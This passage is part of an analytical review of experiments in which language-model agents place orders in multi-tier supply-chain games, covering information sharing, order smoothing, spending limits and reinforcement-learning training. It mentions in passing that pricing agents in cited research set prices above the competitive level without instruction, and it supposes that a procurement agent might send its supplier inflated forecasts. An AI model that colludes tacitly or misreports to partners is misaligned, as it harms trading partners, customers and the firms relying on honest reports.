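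The fall is consistent with better ordering software but is weak evidence for it. The accounts do not record which software each company had adopted, and amplification fell by 11.6 percentage points in manufacturing but rose by 17.5 points in wholesale.

Caterpillar, which makes construction machinery, began sharing sales data and order forecasts with its suppliers in 2000. It also required each supplier to plan for swings in orders, and later promised not to change an order for three months after placing it. The amplification of non-seasonal changes in demand in its purchases fell from about 80% of the variance of its sales before 2000 to about 3% afterwards. Bray and Mendelson chose Caterpillar as an example of success, and other things about its business changed over the same years, so most firms should not expect as large an improvement. They credit changes in the terms on which Caterpillar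 dealt with its suppliers, which a procurement agent that took over only the ordering would not bring about.

### Which decisions an agent takes over

"AI purchasing agent" can refer to software with very different powers. An agent that matches invoices to deliveries, finds suppliers or drafts contracts does not directly affect how much a firm orders. One that negotiates prices can affect it indirectly, because a bulk discount gives the firm a reason to stockpile. In the experiments with language models, the agents choose the quantity themselves, so a firm that uses AI only for paperwork provides no evidence about such agents.

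Even an agent that chooses quantities may be allowed to order alone only up to a certain value, with a person approving anything larger. This limit would catch an order for 30,000 cases, like the one a wholesaler placed in the constant-demand game, but not an agent that orders 24 cases one week and none the next, because each order is small. Waiting for approval also lengthens the lead time that the agent's target has to cover.

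Vendors' claims about savings need similar care, because an agent can cut its own firm's costs and still make the chain less stable, as in Jiang and colleagues' mixed teams. A savings figure is useful evidence about stability only if the vendor also reports how much the agent's orders varied.

### The data that would settle the question

These studies show that real firms amplify swings in demand and that people often overrule their ordering software. None of them measured what happens when AI agents at several firms buy from one another. The company accounts end in 2009 at the latest, long before language-model agents existed, and each field experiment followed a single retailer.

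Bray and Mendelson say the ideal data for studying the bullwhip effect would be frequent records of demand and orders for each product in several separate supply chains. They thought such a collection was unlikely to appear soon. *Masking the bullwhip effect in retail* (2015) later used data that partly fit this description: weekly orders and sales for individual products, which avoid the problems of quarterly accounts.

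For AI agents, the records would also have to show whether a fixed rule, a trained policy, a language model or a person placed each order. Where a person changed an agent's order, researchers would need both the original and the revised quantity. They would also need the dates of any changes to the model or the prompt, since either could change how the agent orders. The records should include orders as the agent placed them, even those that the supplier cut or the buyer cancelled, because delivery records alone don't show when buyers inflated their orders during a shortage.

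One product would not be enough, because comparing a year of its weekly orders before an agent took over with a year after would show the change in order variance only to within a factor of about 1.7 in either direction, even if the orders were independent and followed a bell curve. With 100 products whose orders were unrelated, the margin would shrink to about 6%. In practice it would be wider, because one agent is likely to make similar mistakes with many products.

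Researchers would have to compare pairs of trading partners to measure how their agents interact. Suppose an agent at the buyer alone raises the variance of the supplier's own orders by 20%, and an agent at the supplier alone raises it by 10%. If the effects multiply, agents at both firms should raise it by 32%. A much larger increase would mean that the agents were worsening each other's effects. Researchers could make this comparison if firms adopted agents at different times, but only if both partners allowed their records to be combined.

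## Tests of information sharing

In most of the swings described so far, a supplier could not tell why an order had changed. Firms can try to fix this by sharing the data behind their orders. A retailer might send its daily sales to every firm upstream, or all the tiers might share their stock records with one another. Sharing such data is the best-known remedy for the bullwhip effect. It usually helps, but how much depends on which data the firms share and how the recipients use them.

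### Adding instead of multiplying

In *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* (2000), Chen and colleagues compared a chain in which only the retailer sees customer demand with one in which every tier does. Suppose each tier forecasts with the plain average of the last five periods and keeps a target of two periods of forecast demand. (In their model this is a lead time of two, because they count the gap between orders as part of the lead time.)

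Suppose a retailer's customers have been buying 100 cases a period and then buy 110. The retailer's average rises by two cases and its target by four, so it orders 114. If the wholesaler sees only this order, it raises its target by 5.6 and orders about 120. The distributor then orders about 127 and the factory about 138. If every tier sees that the retailer's customers bought 110, each raises its target by four, and the orders are 114, 118, 122 and 126. Each tier above the retailer still adds four cases to the order it receives, but it no longer mistakes restocking by the tier below for customer demand.

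With sharing, the order at any tier is:

order = newest demand + (T/p) × (newest demand − demand that just left the average)

Here p is the number of periods in the average, and T is the total lead time, meaning the targets of that tier and all the tiers below it added together. If customer demand is independent from period to period, the variances of the two demand figures add, which gives the bullwhip ratio:

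ratio with sharing = (1 + T/p)² + (T/p)² = 1 + 2T/p + 2T²/p²

Without sharing, each tier multiplies the variance by at least 1 + 2a/p + 2a²/p², where *a* is that tier's own target. In the example, this minimum is 2.12 per tier.

| Tier | Without sharing, lower bound | Without sharing, exact | With sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Wholesaler | 4.5 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| Distributor | 9.5 | 13.5 | 6.3 |
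| Factory | 20.2 | 37.7 | 9.3 |

Sharing cuts the factory's ratio from at least 20 to about nine. The gap widens in longer chains, because a product over tiers grows much faster than the square of the total lead time. With ten tiers, sharing would cut the ratio from at least 1,800 to 41.

An amplification of nine is still large, and the formula covers only the part caused by forecasting. Shared sales data do not remove the reasons for ordering in batches, stockpiling at a discount or exaggerating an order during a shortage, but they can help a supplier interpret such orders. In MANGO Arena, for example, a distributor that could see steady customer purchases would have known that a gap in the retailer's orders did not mean business had collapsed.

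### Who gains, and what the supplier already knows

*The Value of Information Sharing in a Two-Level Supply Chain* (Lee, So and Tang, 2000) models a retailer that tells a manufacturer what customers are buying. The manufacturer can then forecast the retailer's orders more accurately, so it needs less stock. It saves the most when demand varies a lot, when high or low demand tends to persist, and when supply takes a long time. The retailer gains nothing directly, because the model assumes that it receives its goods on time either way. It therefore has little reason to share its data unless the manufacturer offers something in return, such as a lower price or faster delivery.

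Raghunathan (2001) replied in *Information Sharing in a Supply Chain* that the manufacturer could work out most of this from orders it already had. The forecasting rule in the section on mathematical models shows how. A retailer with a target of three weeks' demand, a smoothing weight of 0.2 and a forecast of 100 cases orders 1.6 × demand − 60. If the manufacturer knows these settings and receives an order for 116 cases, it can calculate that customers bought 110. It can then update the retailer's forecast to 102 and work out demand from the next order in the same way. In Raghunathan's analysis, the value of sharing shrinks towards zero as the order history grows.

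The reply depends on the retailer following a known rule exactly. A language-model agent has no such rule, and its orders can differ between runs with the same demand. If it ordered eight cases too many in the example, the manufacturer would conclude that customers had bought 115 cases and carry the error into its next calculation. Sales data may therefore be more useful to a supplier when the retailer uses a language-model agent than when it follows a fixed rule.

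### Experiments with people

Croson and Donohue ran a second version of their beer game in which everyone could see the stock at all four tiers. The players already knew the pattern of customer demand, so sales data would have done little to help them predict it. With stock data, they could see when the tier they supplied was running low and would soon order more. Orders became steadier (p = 0.028), mainly upstream. But the players still amplified demand and gave too little weight to goods they had ordered but not yet received.

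The two large replications were less conclusive. Jiang and colleagues compared their results with those of four language-model teams that played with and without the same kind of stock data.

| Players | Median order variance without sharing | Median order variance with sharing | Change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas students | 20.5 | 17.6 | −14% | 0.221 |
| Wisconsin students | 30.9 | 19.8 | −36% | 0.048 |
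| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.7 | 11.1 | −41% | <0.001 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.3 | 9.5 | −23% | 0.042 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.1 | 20.7 | −10% | 0.044 |
| GPT-5 | 13.9 | 11.9 | −14% | 0.018 |

Median order variance fell in all six groups with information sharing. But sharing did not protect the student teams from extreme players. At Wisconsin, the mean order variance rose from 1,148 to 4,647, although the median fell by a third.

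Sales data can also mislead. Steckel, Gupta and Banerji (2004), in *Supply Chain Decision Making*, gave upstream players the retailer's sales figures and found that the benefit depended on the pattern of demand. When customer demand kept changing, the figures could distract players from the orders they had to fill and the goods already on their way. For example, a factory might see rising sales and increase production while the distributor's warehouse was still full, although the orders the factory received next would depend on that stock as well as on customer demand.

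### Sharing customer demand with language models

Long and colleagues tested information sharing by adding an "orchestrator", an agent that could see the whole chain and passed selected data to the four ordering agents but placed no orders itself. In one version, it told every tier what customers had bought that week. The table shows average costs in the 20-week game.

| Model | No sharing | Current demand shared | Change |
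|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | $7,093 | $4,383 | −38% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | $2,080 | $1,559 | −25% |
| GPT-5 mini | $2,142 | $1,765 | −18% |
| Best small model | $728 | $678 | −7% |

Costs vary so much between identical games that only GPT-4o mini's saving is clearly real. If each average comes from 30 runs and sharing left the spread of costs unchanged, GPT-4o mini's saving is more than 11 standard errors, Llama's is about two and GPT-5 mini's is about one and a half. All four models improved, which makes it more likely that the smaller savings are real too.

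The game also makes this kind of sharing unusually helpful. After the single step in demand, every tier should eventually settle on ordering eight cases. The orchestrator gives the agents that number when it announces customer demand each week. Current demand would be a less reliable guide in a market where sales keep changing, as it was for the players in the experiment by Steckel and colleagues.

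In another version, the orchestrator added five weeks of demand history and an analysis of how much demand varied. GPT-4o mini's cost fell to $2,171, 69% below its cost without sharing and almost the same as GPT-5 mini's. More advanced models did worse with the history and analysis than with current demand alone. Long and colleagues suggest that the extra material distracted these models. The researchers publish no costs for this comparison, so the advanced models may still have done better with the extra material than with no shared data.

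The difference may arise because a weak model benefits from being given an analysis, while a stronger one can do its own and may read too much into a report on volatility. In this game, a five-week history that includes the step makes demand look variable after it has stopped changing, so an agent that relies on the report could add safety stock it does not need. A test with variable demand would show whether the history itself causes the problem or only a misleading summary of it.

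### Two different results for stock data

Long and colleagues also report that inventory data helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse. That conflicts with the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, where showing every agent the stock and backlog of all four tiers lowered costs and made orders steadier in every team.

| Team | Mean bullwhip ratio without sharing | Mean bullwhip ratio with sharing | Change in total cost |
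|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.9 | 3.0 | −22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.4 | 2.7 | −16% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.8 | 6.1 | −9% |
| GPT-5 | 4.7 | 2.1 | −27% |

For GPT-5, most of the improvement came from the worst cases. Its mean order variance fell by 56%, but its median fell by only 14%, and the standard deviation dropped from 46 to 9. In mixed teams, a single stronger agent upstream had cut its own costs and raised everyone else's, and sharing information removed this effect.

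The experiment changed the agents' instructions as well as their data. Agents without shared data were instructed to decide solely on the basis of their own situation, while agents with shared data were instructed to review the whole chain thoroughly and "make globally optimal decisions". That second instruction might lead an agent to order more steadily even without new data, because it gives the agent a reason to consider how a large order would affect its supplier. The improvement could therefore come from the stock figures, the instruction or both. The p-values also look too low, because the tests appear to treat the four tiers of one game as independent results. One tier's erratic orders affect the other tiers' orders, so 32 games provide less evidence than 128 separate players would.

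The instruction is probably the most important difference between the two studies. Long and colleagues kept their ambiguous goal, so their agents could consider only their own costs.

The two groups may also have shared different information. Jiang and colleagues gave each agent the stock and backlog of the other firms. Long and colleagues mention inventory position and pipeline inventory (goods on order) but do not specify whose. If they gave each agent only its own figures, they tested whether the models could use information about their own goods on order, not whether firms should share their records with each other.

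The pattern of demand could also matter. In the first worked example, the counting retailer ordered everything it needed in week 5, but its stock kept falling over the next three weeks, from eight cases to a backlog of four. A wholesaler with access to the retailer's stock level would see a worsening shortage that the retailer had already dealt with. If the wholesaler ordered extra stock each week in response, it would repeat the forgetful agent's mistake, but for its customer's shortage instead of its own. After a permanent jump in demand, like the one in the game that Long and colleagues used, every tier faces this risk. Random demand between zero and eight cases, as in the game that Jiang and colleagues used, causes smaller shortages that often reverse by themselves.

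If this explanation is right, firms should share data on goods on order as well as on stock. Sharing that data would not correct the agents' own neglect of the supply line, which persisted with shared data in every team that Jiang and colleagues tested.

The age of the models explains less. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 are older models without reasoning training, and sharing helped them. But Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier test with GPT-4 in which sharing had no significant effect (p = 0.573). The simplest way to settle the question would be to run the same models in both games, with and without stock data, and with and without the instruction to consider the whole chain.

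### Sharing between only some of the firms

Two firms can agree to share information more easily than four. In *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested agreements in which only one pair of neighbours shared information: the retailer and wholesaler, the wholesaler and distributor, or the distributor and factory. They compared these with no sharing and full sharing, using teams of DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen 2.5-32B and Llama 3.1-8B. They ran 32 games of 20 periods for each arrangement.

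Sharing significantly reduced order variance in every arrangement, and the researchers describe the benefits of a single agreement as comparable to those of full sharing. If so, a retailer and its wholesaler could act without waiting for other firms. But the study does not report the variances for these two arrangements side by side, so readers cannot check how close they were. It is also much easier to show that both arrangements reduce variance than to show that they reduce it equally.

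The theory gives a reason for doubt, at least where firms share customer demand. In the five-period example, a pact between the retailer and the wholesaler lowers the factory's exact ratio from 37.7 to 26.7, while full sharing lowers it to 9.3. The pact therefore achieves about two-fifths of the full benefit. The distributor and the factory still treat the orders they receive as demand and amplify the variation in them. Stock data might work differently, because firms would use them to anticipate the next order instead of replacing the forecast.

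DeepSeek's orders varied less than Qwen's, and Qwen's varied less than Llama's, whether the agents shared all, some or none of their information. The researchers then substituted stronger models for the two Llama agents in a pact. The mixed team's order variance closely resembled that of an all-Qwen team.

This result is more encouraging than the earlier one, in which a lone strong agent upstream made the chain less stable. Two neighbours that upgrade together and share data may avoid that problem. But the comparison relies on how similar the two distributions look, and it does not show how much the stronger models and the data-sharing pact each contributed, because they were introduced together.

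### Agents that negotiate their orders

Jannelli and colleagues went beyond data sharing by having neighbouring agents negotiate the size of each order, which each agent would otherwise set on its own. They used a three-tier chain with two Google models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. Customer demand ranged from zero to 20 units, with a spike, and no order could exceed 100.

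In the negotiating version, a simple formula suggests an order for each of the two agents, and these two figures set the limits of the bargaining range. The downstream agent opens, the two exchange proposals three times, and then each names a final quantity. They usually settled near the middle of the range. When they did not, the downstream agent tended to hold its position and the upstream agent tended to give way. The agents agreed on orders in pairs and never made a plan for the whole chain.

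The table gives total costs when the goal was to keep costs low. The forecasting tool fits a straight line to the last 30 periods of demand.

| Arrangement | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting tool alone, no language model | 16,645 | 16,645 |
| Language models alone | 172,624 | 221,532 |
| Neighbours share information | 116,508 | 80,822 |
| Language models with the tool | 16,645 | 15,967 |
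| Sharing with the tool | 13,431 | 25,947 |
| Negotiation with the tool | 15,393 | 12,790 |

Sharing alone cut costs by 33% with Pro and 64% with Flash. (The paper's text gives 92.8% for Flash, but that figure matches the effect of the tool.) The tool cut costs by more than 90% with either model. Once the agents had the tool, talking to each other made little consistent difference. With Flash, negotiation gave the lowest cost, while adding simple sharing to the tool raised costs by almost two-thirds. With Pro, negotiation resulted in costs 15% higher than simple sharing did.

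Most of the benefit therefore came from a forecast that a spreadsheet could produce. Jannelli and colleagues ran each arrangement only once, on one demand pattern, so differences of a few thousand may not mean much. The models are also long out of date, and a current model might need less help with forecasting.

In a separate set of runs, the goal was to keep orders steady. Jannelli and colleagues divided the standard deviation of each tier's orders by their average, then multiplied the results across the three tiers, so a lower score means steadier orders. Pro scored 4.54 without communication, 0.76 with sharing and 0.26 with negotiation. Flash's agents ordered most steadily without communication, scoring 0.37, compared with 0.52 with sharing and 0.51 with negotiation.

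Steadier ordering sometimes cost more. Flash's agents incurred costs of 213,657 when they negotiated, four times as much as when they only shared information. An agent can score perfectly on the steadiness measure by ordering the same amount every period, regardless of what customers buy. The bargaining range came from a formula for the most economical batch size, which ignores current stock, so agents can agree on a poor quantity if the formula suggests one.

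### A collaboration that starved the shop

*The Collaboration Paradox* (Dhar, 2026) reports a simulation in which collaboration made a supply chain perform worse. A supplier, a manufacturer and a retailer served customers who bought about 10 units a day for 150 days. In the non-AI baseline, each firm ordered up to a fixed target. This baseline chain filled only about 11% of customer demand under most of the disruptions tested, such as a slow supplier or blocked transport.

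The collaborative version was based on vendor-managed inventory, a real practice in which a supplier monitors its customer's stock and decides when to replenish it. The manufacturer placed combined orders for itself and the retailer. Early designs often met less than 5% of demand. The manufacturer's orders were correct, but the program had no step for sending the goods on to the retailer, which had stopped ordering for itself. Stock therefore built up in the manufacturer's warehouse while the retailer ran out.

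Dhar calls this a "collaboration paradox" and describes the agents as hoarding, but no agent decided to keep the goods. The result is still a useful warning for firms that hand over their ordering. In a normal chain, the retailer's order is also the instruction to ship, so these firms need something else to trigger the delivery.

When Dhar added a rule for sending stock downstream, the chain filled all customer demand under each of three responses to a transport disruption. This shows that fixing the delivery rule restored service, but not that intelligent agents were necessary. The experiment is weak evidence about language models because a search chose among three responses that Dhar had written in advance, and a fixed script stood in for the model's output. The baseline was also poor, since a fixed target that covers the lead time should fill far more than 11% of steady demand.

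### Why firms hold back their data

Even where sharing would help the chain, a firm may have good reasons to refuse. A supplier that sees a retailer's sales can learn which products are doing well and how much the retailer depends on it, and can use both in the next price negotiation. If the supplier also serves the retailer's rivals, the figures could reach them. Jiang, Hong and colleagues write that full sharing is rarely practical because of the risk of leaks and the lack of trust.

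An orchestrator adds a difficulty, because some organization has to run it and see everyone's data. Competition law generally treats an exchange of plans between rivals more strictly than a retailer's reports to its own supplier. A central agent that advises several competing retailers could turn such reports into an exchange between rivals without anyone intending it. Dhar cites research in which pricing agents set prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. The information-sharing experiments could not detect anything similar among ordering agents, because each experiment had only one firm at each tier.

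Firms may also share false data. Zhang and colleagues describe a forecast game from behavioural research in which a buyer knows more about future demand than its supplier and can send a free message before the supplier builds capacity. If the buyer expects to need 100 units but says 130, the supplier pays for extra capacity that protects the buyer from shortages. A supplier that expects this should ignore the message, so it will not believe even an honest buyer's forecast.

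People are more honest and more trusting than this reasoning predicts. In *Trust in Forecast Information Sharing*, Özer, Zheng and Chen (2011) found that buyers' messages carried some real information and that suppliers partly relied on them. A procurement agent told to minimize its own firm's costs may be less honest, or its supplier's agent may be too trusting. Zhang and colleagues included the game in their tests of older language models. The models often reproduced the direction of human effects, but these results do not show how agents would behave when their owners' money is at stake.

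Past sales are safer to rely on than forecasts. A supplier knows how much it has shipped to a retailer, so the retailer cannot report sales far above that total for long without explaining where the goods came from. A forecast cannot be checked in a similar way until the period it covers is over. This is a practical reason to begin by sharing current sales, which also gave Long and colleagues their most consistent results.

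Even when firms share data honestly, too many of them can act on it. The typhoon warning reached every tier, and several companies built up a buffer of stock that only the importer needed. Shared sales figures could have the same effect if each agent responds to a surge in sales by adding its own safety margin.

### Noise that customer data cannot remove

The model that Long and colleagues use suggests that sharing customer demand can stop suppliers from amplifying the inconsistency in an agent's decisions, though it does not make those decisions more consistent. In the earlier example with random errors in every tier's target, the errors alone gave the factory's orders a variance of about 65, because each supplier mistook its customer's errors for changes in demand. If every tier forecasts from customer demand instead, errors still pass upstream in orders, but no tier amplifies them. The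 variance at the factory falls to eight, two from each tier's own errors.

This calculation assumes that the agents replace one signal with the other. A language-model agent that receives customer demand alongside a large incoming order may respond to both, and the weight it gives each may vary, which would add a new source of inconsistency. Long and colleagues do not report how sharing changed the run-to-run variance of orders, so the size of the benefit in practice is unknown.

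## Tests of order limits, smoother rules and training on whole-chain cost

Even an agent that sees customer demand can overreact to it, lose track of its own orders, or make different decisions in two identical weeks. Better data do not fix these problems, so researchers have also tried changing how agents order. The oldest approach is to make the agent respond more gently.

### Correcting part of the gap

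Each period, an order-up-to rule closes the whole gap between the inventory position and its target. Dejonckheere, Disney and colleagues (2003), in *Measuring and avoiding the bullwhip effect*, showed that this amplifies demand under each of three forecasting methods. They proposed closing only a fraction of the gap at a time:

order = expected demand + s × [(desired stock − net stock) + (desired supply line − supply line)]

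This is the rule that researchers fitted to beer-game players, except that it counts the whole supply line. When s = 1, it is the order-up-to rule. A smaller s spreads each correction over several orders.

Take a retailer that knows customers buy 100 cases a week on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and never changes its forecast. One week it sells 120. With s = 1, it orders 120 and then returns to 100. With s = 0.5, it orders 110, then 105, then 102.5, and so on until it has replaced all 20 extra cases. Each order's departure from 100 is (1 − s) times the last departure plus s times the new surprise. If demand is independent from week to week with variance V, this gives:

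order variance = V × s / (2 − s)

Smoother ordering requires the retailer to hold more stock, because it takes longer to replace what it sells. If its stock must cover three weeks of surprises in demand before a new order can help, the variance of the stock is V × [2 + 1/(s(2 − s))]. The table shows the safety stock that would prevent stockouts in 95% of weeks if demand follows a bell curve.

| Share of gap corrected (s) | Order variance relative to demand | Standard deviation of orders (cases) | Safety stock (cases) |
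|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 20.0 | 57 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 11.5 | 60 |
| 25% | 0.14 | 7.6 | 68 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 4.6 | 89 |

Correcting half the gap removes two-thirds of the order variance for only three more cases of stock. Going much further is expensive.

*Taming the bullwhip effect whilst watching customer service* (Disney, Farasyn and colleagues, 2006) also found that a firm can smooth its orders and maintain good service without raising inventory costs much. With some demand patterns, smoothing even reduced stock. This can happen when a week of low demand tends to follow a week of high demand, because a firm that immediately replaces everything it sold in the high week orders too much.

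Smoother ordering is hard to adopt because the buyer pays for the extra stock while the supplier benefits from the steadier orders. Disney and colleagues suggest that the supplier could offer shorter lead times or a payment in return. Without such an offer, an agent that minimizes its own firm's costs has no reason to smooth its orders. Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues note that an order-up-to rule is optimal at every tier of the beer game, so agents there have no reason to smooth either.

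### Smoothing across four tiers

The table overstates the benefit of smoothing because the retailer's forecast never changes. Dejonckheere and colleagues tested a rule that corrects a quarter of the gap and updates its forecast with a smoothing weight of about 0.11. With independent demand, the variance of orders was 0.42 times that of demand, compared with 2.44 for an order-up-to rule with the same forecast. On 128 days of real shipments of a consumer product, the ratios were about 0.75 and 2.04.

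The rule filters out quick changes but still amplifies swings that last longer than about 13 periods. Smoothed orders consist mostly of slow swings, so this amplification matters more at each step upstream. If four tiers all used these settings, the retailer's orders would have 0.42 times the variance of customer demand, but the factory's would have about 1.4 times. A retailer that measured only its own orders would not expect this amplification. The factory's ratio would be at least 35 with four order-up-to tiers, and 0.11 with fixed forecasts and s = 0.5 at every tier.

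Smoothing also slows recovery after a lasting jump in demand. In the first worked example, the counting agent ordered 24 cases in the week of the jump and eight a week afterwards. With s = 0.5, it would order 16, 12, 10 and 9 in successive weeks, approaching eight. When the first enlarged delivery arrives in week 9, the shelf would hold four cases instead of 12.

A firm could smooth a language-model agent's orders without changing the model. Ordinary software would order an amount partway between average demand and the amount the agent proposes. The software would have to report the amount ordered to the agent, or the agent would miscount its supply line.

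Smoothing should reduce the agent's inconsistency as well as its response to demand. Under the order-up-to rule, random errors in the target with a variance of 1 add 2 to the variance of a tier's orders. Correcting only half the gap reduces the added variance to 1/3. An agent that ignores its supply line needs more smoothing. For a four-week lead time, the stability limit is about 45%, so going a quarter of the way to the agent's proposal would stay under the limit, but going halfway would not. The language-model experiments described so far did not test this kind of smoothing.

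### A limit on total spending

Long and colleagues capped each agent's total spending over the 25-week game at twice total customer demand. Customers buy 184 cases in the game, so each tier can order at most 368 if the limit is measured in cases.

With Qwen-3 4B, the limit cut the average cost by 22%, from $1,585 to about $1,240. The standard deviation between runs fell from 26% to 12% of the average. The cost of the most expensive of the 30 runs fell by 45%, from $2,847 to about $1,570, which is close to the average cost without the limit.

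The 20-week games show how the effect varied between models.

| Model | No limit | Spending limit | Change | Limit and current demand shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | $7,093 | $4,351 | −39% | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | $2,080 | $1,235 | −41% | $1,063 |
| GPT-5 mini | $2,142 | $1,608 | −25% | $1,596 |
| Best small model | $728 | $708 | −3% | $652 |

The savings for GPT-4o mini and Llama are too large to be due to chance. GPT-5 mini's saving is a little over two standard errors if each average comes from 30 runs with the earlier spread, and the small model's $20 saving is not meaningful by itself. With both remedies, the small model spent less than every student team. Long and colleagues report this as an 80% saving over the average team, but the same model saved 77% without either remedy.

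For GPT-5 mini, sharing current demand saved $377 without an order limit but only $12 with one. Perhaps both remedies prevent the same overreactions. Or the agent may learn about future demand from the limit. The prompt has a slot for the budget, and an agent that has so far seen orders for four cases a week could infer from a budget of 288 cases over 20 weeks that it may need many more. An experiment could separate these explanations by enforcing the limit without telling the agent about it.

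### When the limit is wrong

Long and colleagues set the order limit already knowing what customers would buy. A firm has to estimate demand, and a limit based on a wrong estimate can seem harmless at first and do damage much later.

A hypothetical retailer expects to sell four cases a week for 25 weeks, or 100 in total, and limits its agent to ordering 200 over that period. The agent is the counting agent from the first worked example, with a four-week lead time. If demand doubles to eight cases a week in week 5, the agent needs exactly 200 cases, which the limit allows. If demand triples to 12, the agent orders 44 cases that week to refill its supply line and 12 a week after that. It reaches the limit in week 17. Deliveries stop from week 22, and by week 25 the retailer owes its customers 40 cases.

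The wholesaler, meanwhile, sees orders fall from 12 cases to none while customers are still buying 12 a week. The limit has then caused the kind of false upstream signal it was supposed to prevent.

A total limit also does little to stop one huge order early in the game. A weekly limit acts sooner, but it only limits the damage from a mistake without correcting it. If the forgetful agent in the first example could order no more than 16 cases a week, its stock would peak at 36 cases instead of 52, but it would still order far too much and then order nothing for five weeks.

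Firms could let the order limit rise with demand, but limits based on the orders each tier receives can escalate up the chain. For example, if each tier may order twice the latest order it received, a retailer whose customers buy eight cases can order 16, the wholesaler 32, the distributor 64 and the factory 128. Basing every tier's limit on customer demand avoids this escalation, but the retailer then has to share its sales figures. The limit would also have to let each tier order extra to refill its supply line after a real increase in demand.

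### Training one model for the whole chain

A limit blocks some of an agent's bad orders, while training can make the agent less likely to propose them. Long and colleagues trained Qwen-3 4B with a form of reinforcement learning called Group Relative Policy Optimization. This method needs no critic to predict costs, because it compares games with one another:

1. The model plays a group of games, running all four tiers, and its orders differ from game to game.
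2. For each order, the training program adds up the costs that came after it.
3. It compares that sum with the group's average.
4. It adjusts the model so that orders with below-average later costs become more likely and the others less likely.
5. The adjusted model plays a new group of games.

For example, a wholesaler might order 8, 8, 12 and 30 cases in the same week of four games. If the later costs are $500, $540, $600 and $1,160, the average is $700. Training then makes the first three orders more likely and the order for 30 less likely. Other tiers' decisions also affect later costs, so training will sometimes favor or penalize an order wrongly, but these errors should mostly cancel out over many games.

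Training reduced the average cost of a 25-week game by 40%, from $1,585 to $952. The standard deviation fell from $406 to about $124, or from 26% to 13% of the average. Relative to the average, costs varied about as much as with the spending limit alone, so the main advantage of training over the limit was a lower cost. Adding the limit to the trained model improved it only slightly.

The reward that worked best was low cost for the whole chain, so an order that saved the wholesaler money but left the retailer short could still count as bad. Long and colleagues also used the experience of all four tiers to train one shared model. Either choice can be made without the other, because a shared model can be trained to reduce only the cost to the tier placing each order, and four separate models can each be trained to reduce the cost of the whole chain.

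Firms would not have to share their records once the agents were running, as with centralized training of earlier agents. But they would need chain-wide cost data for the training and would have to agree to use the resulting model. Long and colleagues recommend spending limits where a firm cannot get such data or cannot retrain its model, as with closed models like GPT.

### Whether local optimization fails

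Long and colleagues also trained a separate model for each tier, using only that tier's stock and backlog costs. The chain then cost more to run than it did with the untrained model. Run-to-run variance fell slightly, but extreme orders remained. They conclude that improving each agent by a local measure does not produce a stable supply chain.

The result is a warning to firms that plan to train ordering agents independently, but it does not establish a general problem with independent training. The experiment changed the reward and stopped pooling experience at the same time. Each separate model learned from the decisions of one tier instead of four, while its partners were also changing. Any of these differences could have made learning harder.

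The chain's cost is the sum of the four tiers' own costs, so if the total rose after training, at least one tier did worse on the measure it had trained on. That could mean that one agent gained at another's expense, or that the training failed at its own task. Reporting each tier's cost before and after training would help to distinguish the two. If costs fell for three tiers and rose sharply for the fourth, the agents' interests probably conflicted, but if costs rose for all four, the agents had not learned to lower even their own costs.

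Local information can be enough to keep costs low in the beer game, because order-up-to rules use nothing else and achieve this when someone chooses suitable targets. Local rewards may also be of some use, since each tier pays for its own backlog and so has a reason to keep its customer supplied. Among the earlier reinforcement-learning agents, those that minimized a mixture of their own cost and the system's did best.

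Two further experiments would largely settle whether pooled experience or the reward matters more. One would train a single shared model on each tier's own cost, and the other would train four separate models on the whole chain's cost. If the shared model did well and the separate ones did badly, pooled experience would matter more. Independent firms could then benefit from a common model while training each agent only on its own firm's cost.

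### Questioning the model

Changing the prompt takes fewer resources than training. In *Socratic Iterative Reasoning* (2025), Boussioux, Chen and colleagues had a person refine a language model's reasoning by questioning it over several rounds of structured dialogue. They compared the resulting agents with plain GPT-4o in 36-week beer games. They also tested agents that could look up reference material and agents told to reason step by step.

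The questioning reduced costs and order variability, especially at the distributor and the factory, and made decisions more consistent. The agents with reference material had trouble applying it, and telling a model to reason step by step gave it only limited guidance.

The improvement may come as much from the person's expertise as from the dialogue. Someone who understands supply chains can keep asking about goods on order until the model takes them into account, and the final prompt includes that knowledge. A firm could still reuse the prompt, but comparing it with instructions an expert wrote without any dialogue would show what the questioning adds. GPT-4o also lacks the reasoning training of current models, which may need less guidance. The reworded goal that helped GPT-4o mini did not help GPT-5 mini, so a firm should test its prompt again whenever it changes the model.

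### Letting the supplier decide

A firm can also remove an ordering agent altogether. With supplier-managed stock, the arrangement in Dhar's simulation, the retailer places no orders.

This does not remove all the amplification that the retailer's agent would have caused, because the wholesaler now has to plan for both firms' lead times, so each change in its forecast moves a larger target. If each firm needs a target of three weeks' demand and the smoothing weight is 0.2, the wholesaler's orders have five times the variance of customer demand, compared with 6.9 times for two separate agents with no shared data. But sharing customer demand between two separate order-up-to agents would also reduce the figure to five.

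Supplier-managed stock also removes one source of random error. If the random errors in each agent's target have a variance of 1, the errors of two separate agents add at least 7.2 to the variance of the wholesaler's orders. Sharing customer demand lowers that to 4, and supplier-managed stock, which leaves only one agent, lowers it to 2.

Under this arrangement, the retailer has no order to inflate during a shortage, although it can still exaggerate a sales forecast. But it depends on the supplier's agent to keep its shelves stocked. If that agent misjudges demand, no second agent can notice and order more. If the retailer pays for goods on delivery, the supplier may also have a reason to send too many, so the contract needs upper and lower limits on stock.

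## What the evidence implies for deploying many ordering agents

A firm that buys an ordering agent will usually test it on its own products, costs and service targets. An agent can pass such a test and still destabilize the chain, because the test holds the firm's customers and suppliers fixed. When Jiang and colleagues placed one stronger model upstream among weaker ones, its own costs fell, which would have looked like an improvement in a test of that agent alone, but the chain's total cost rose.

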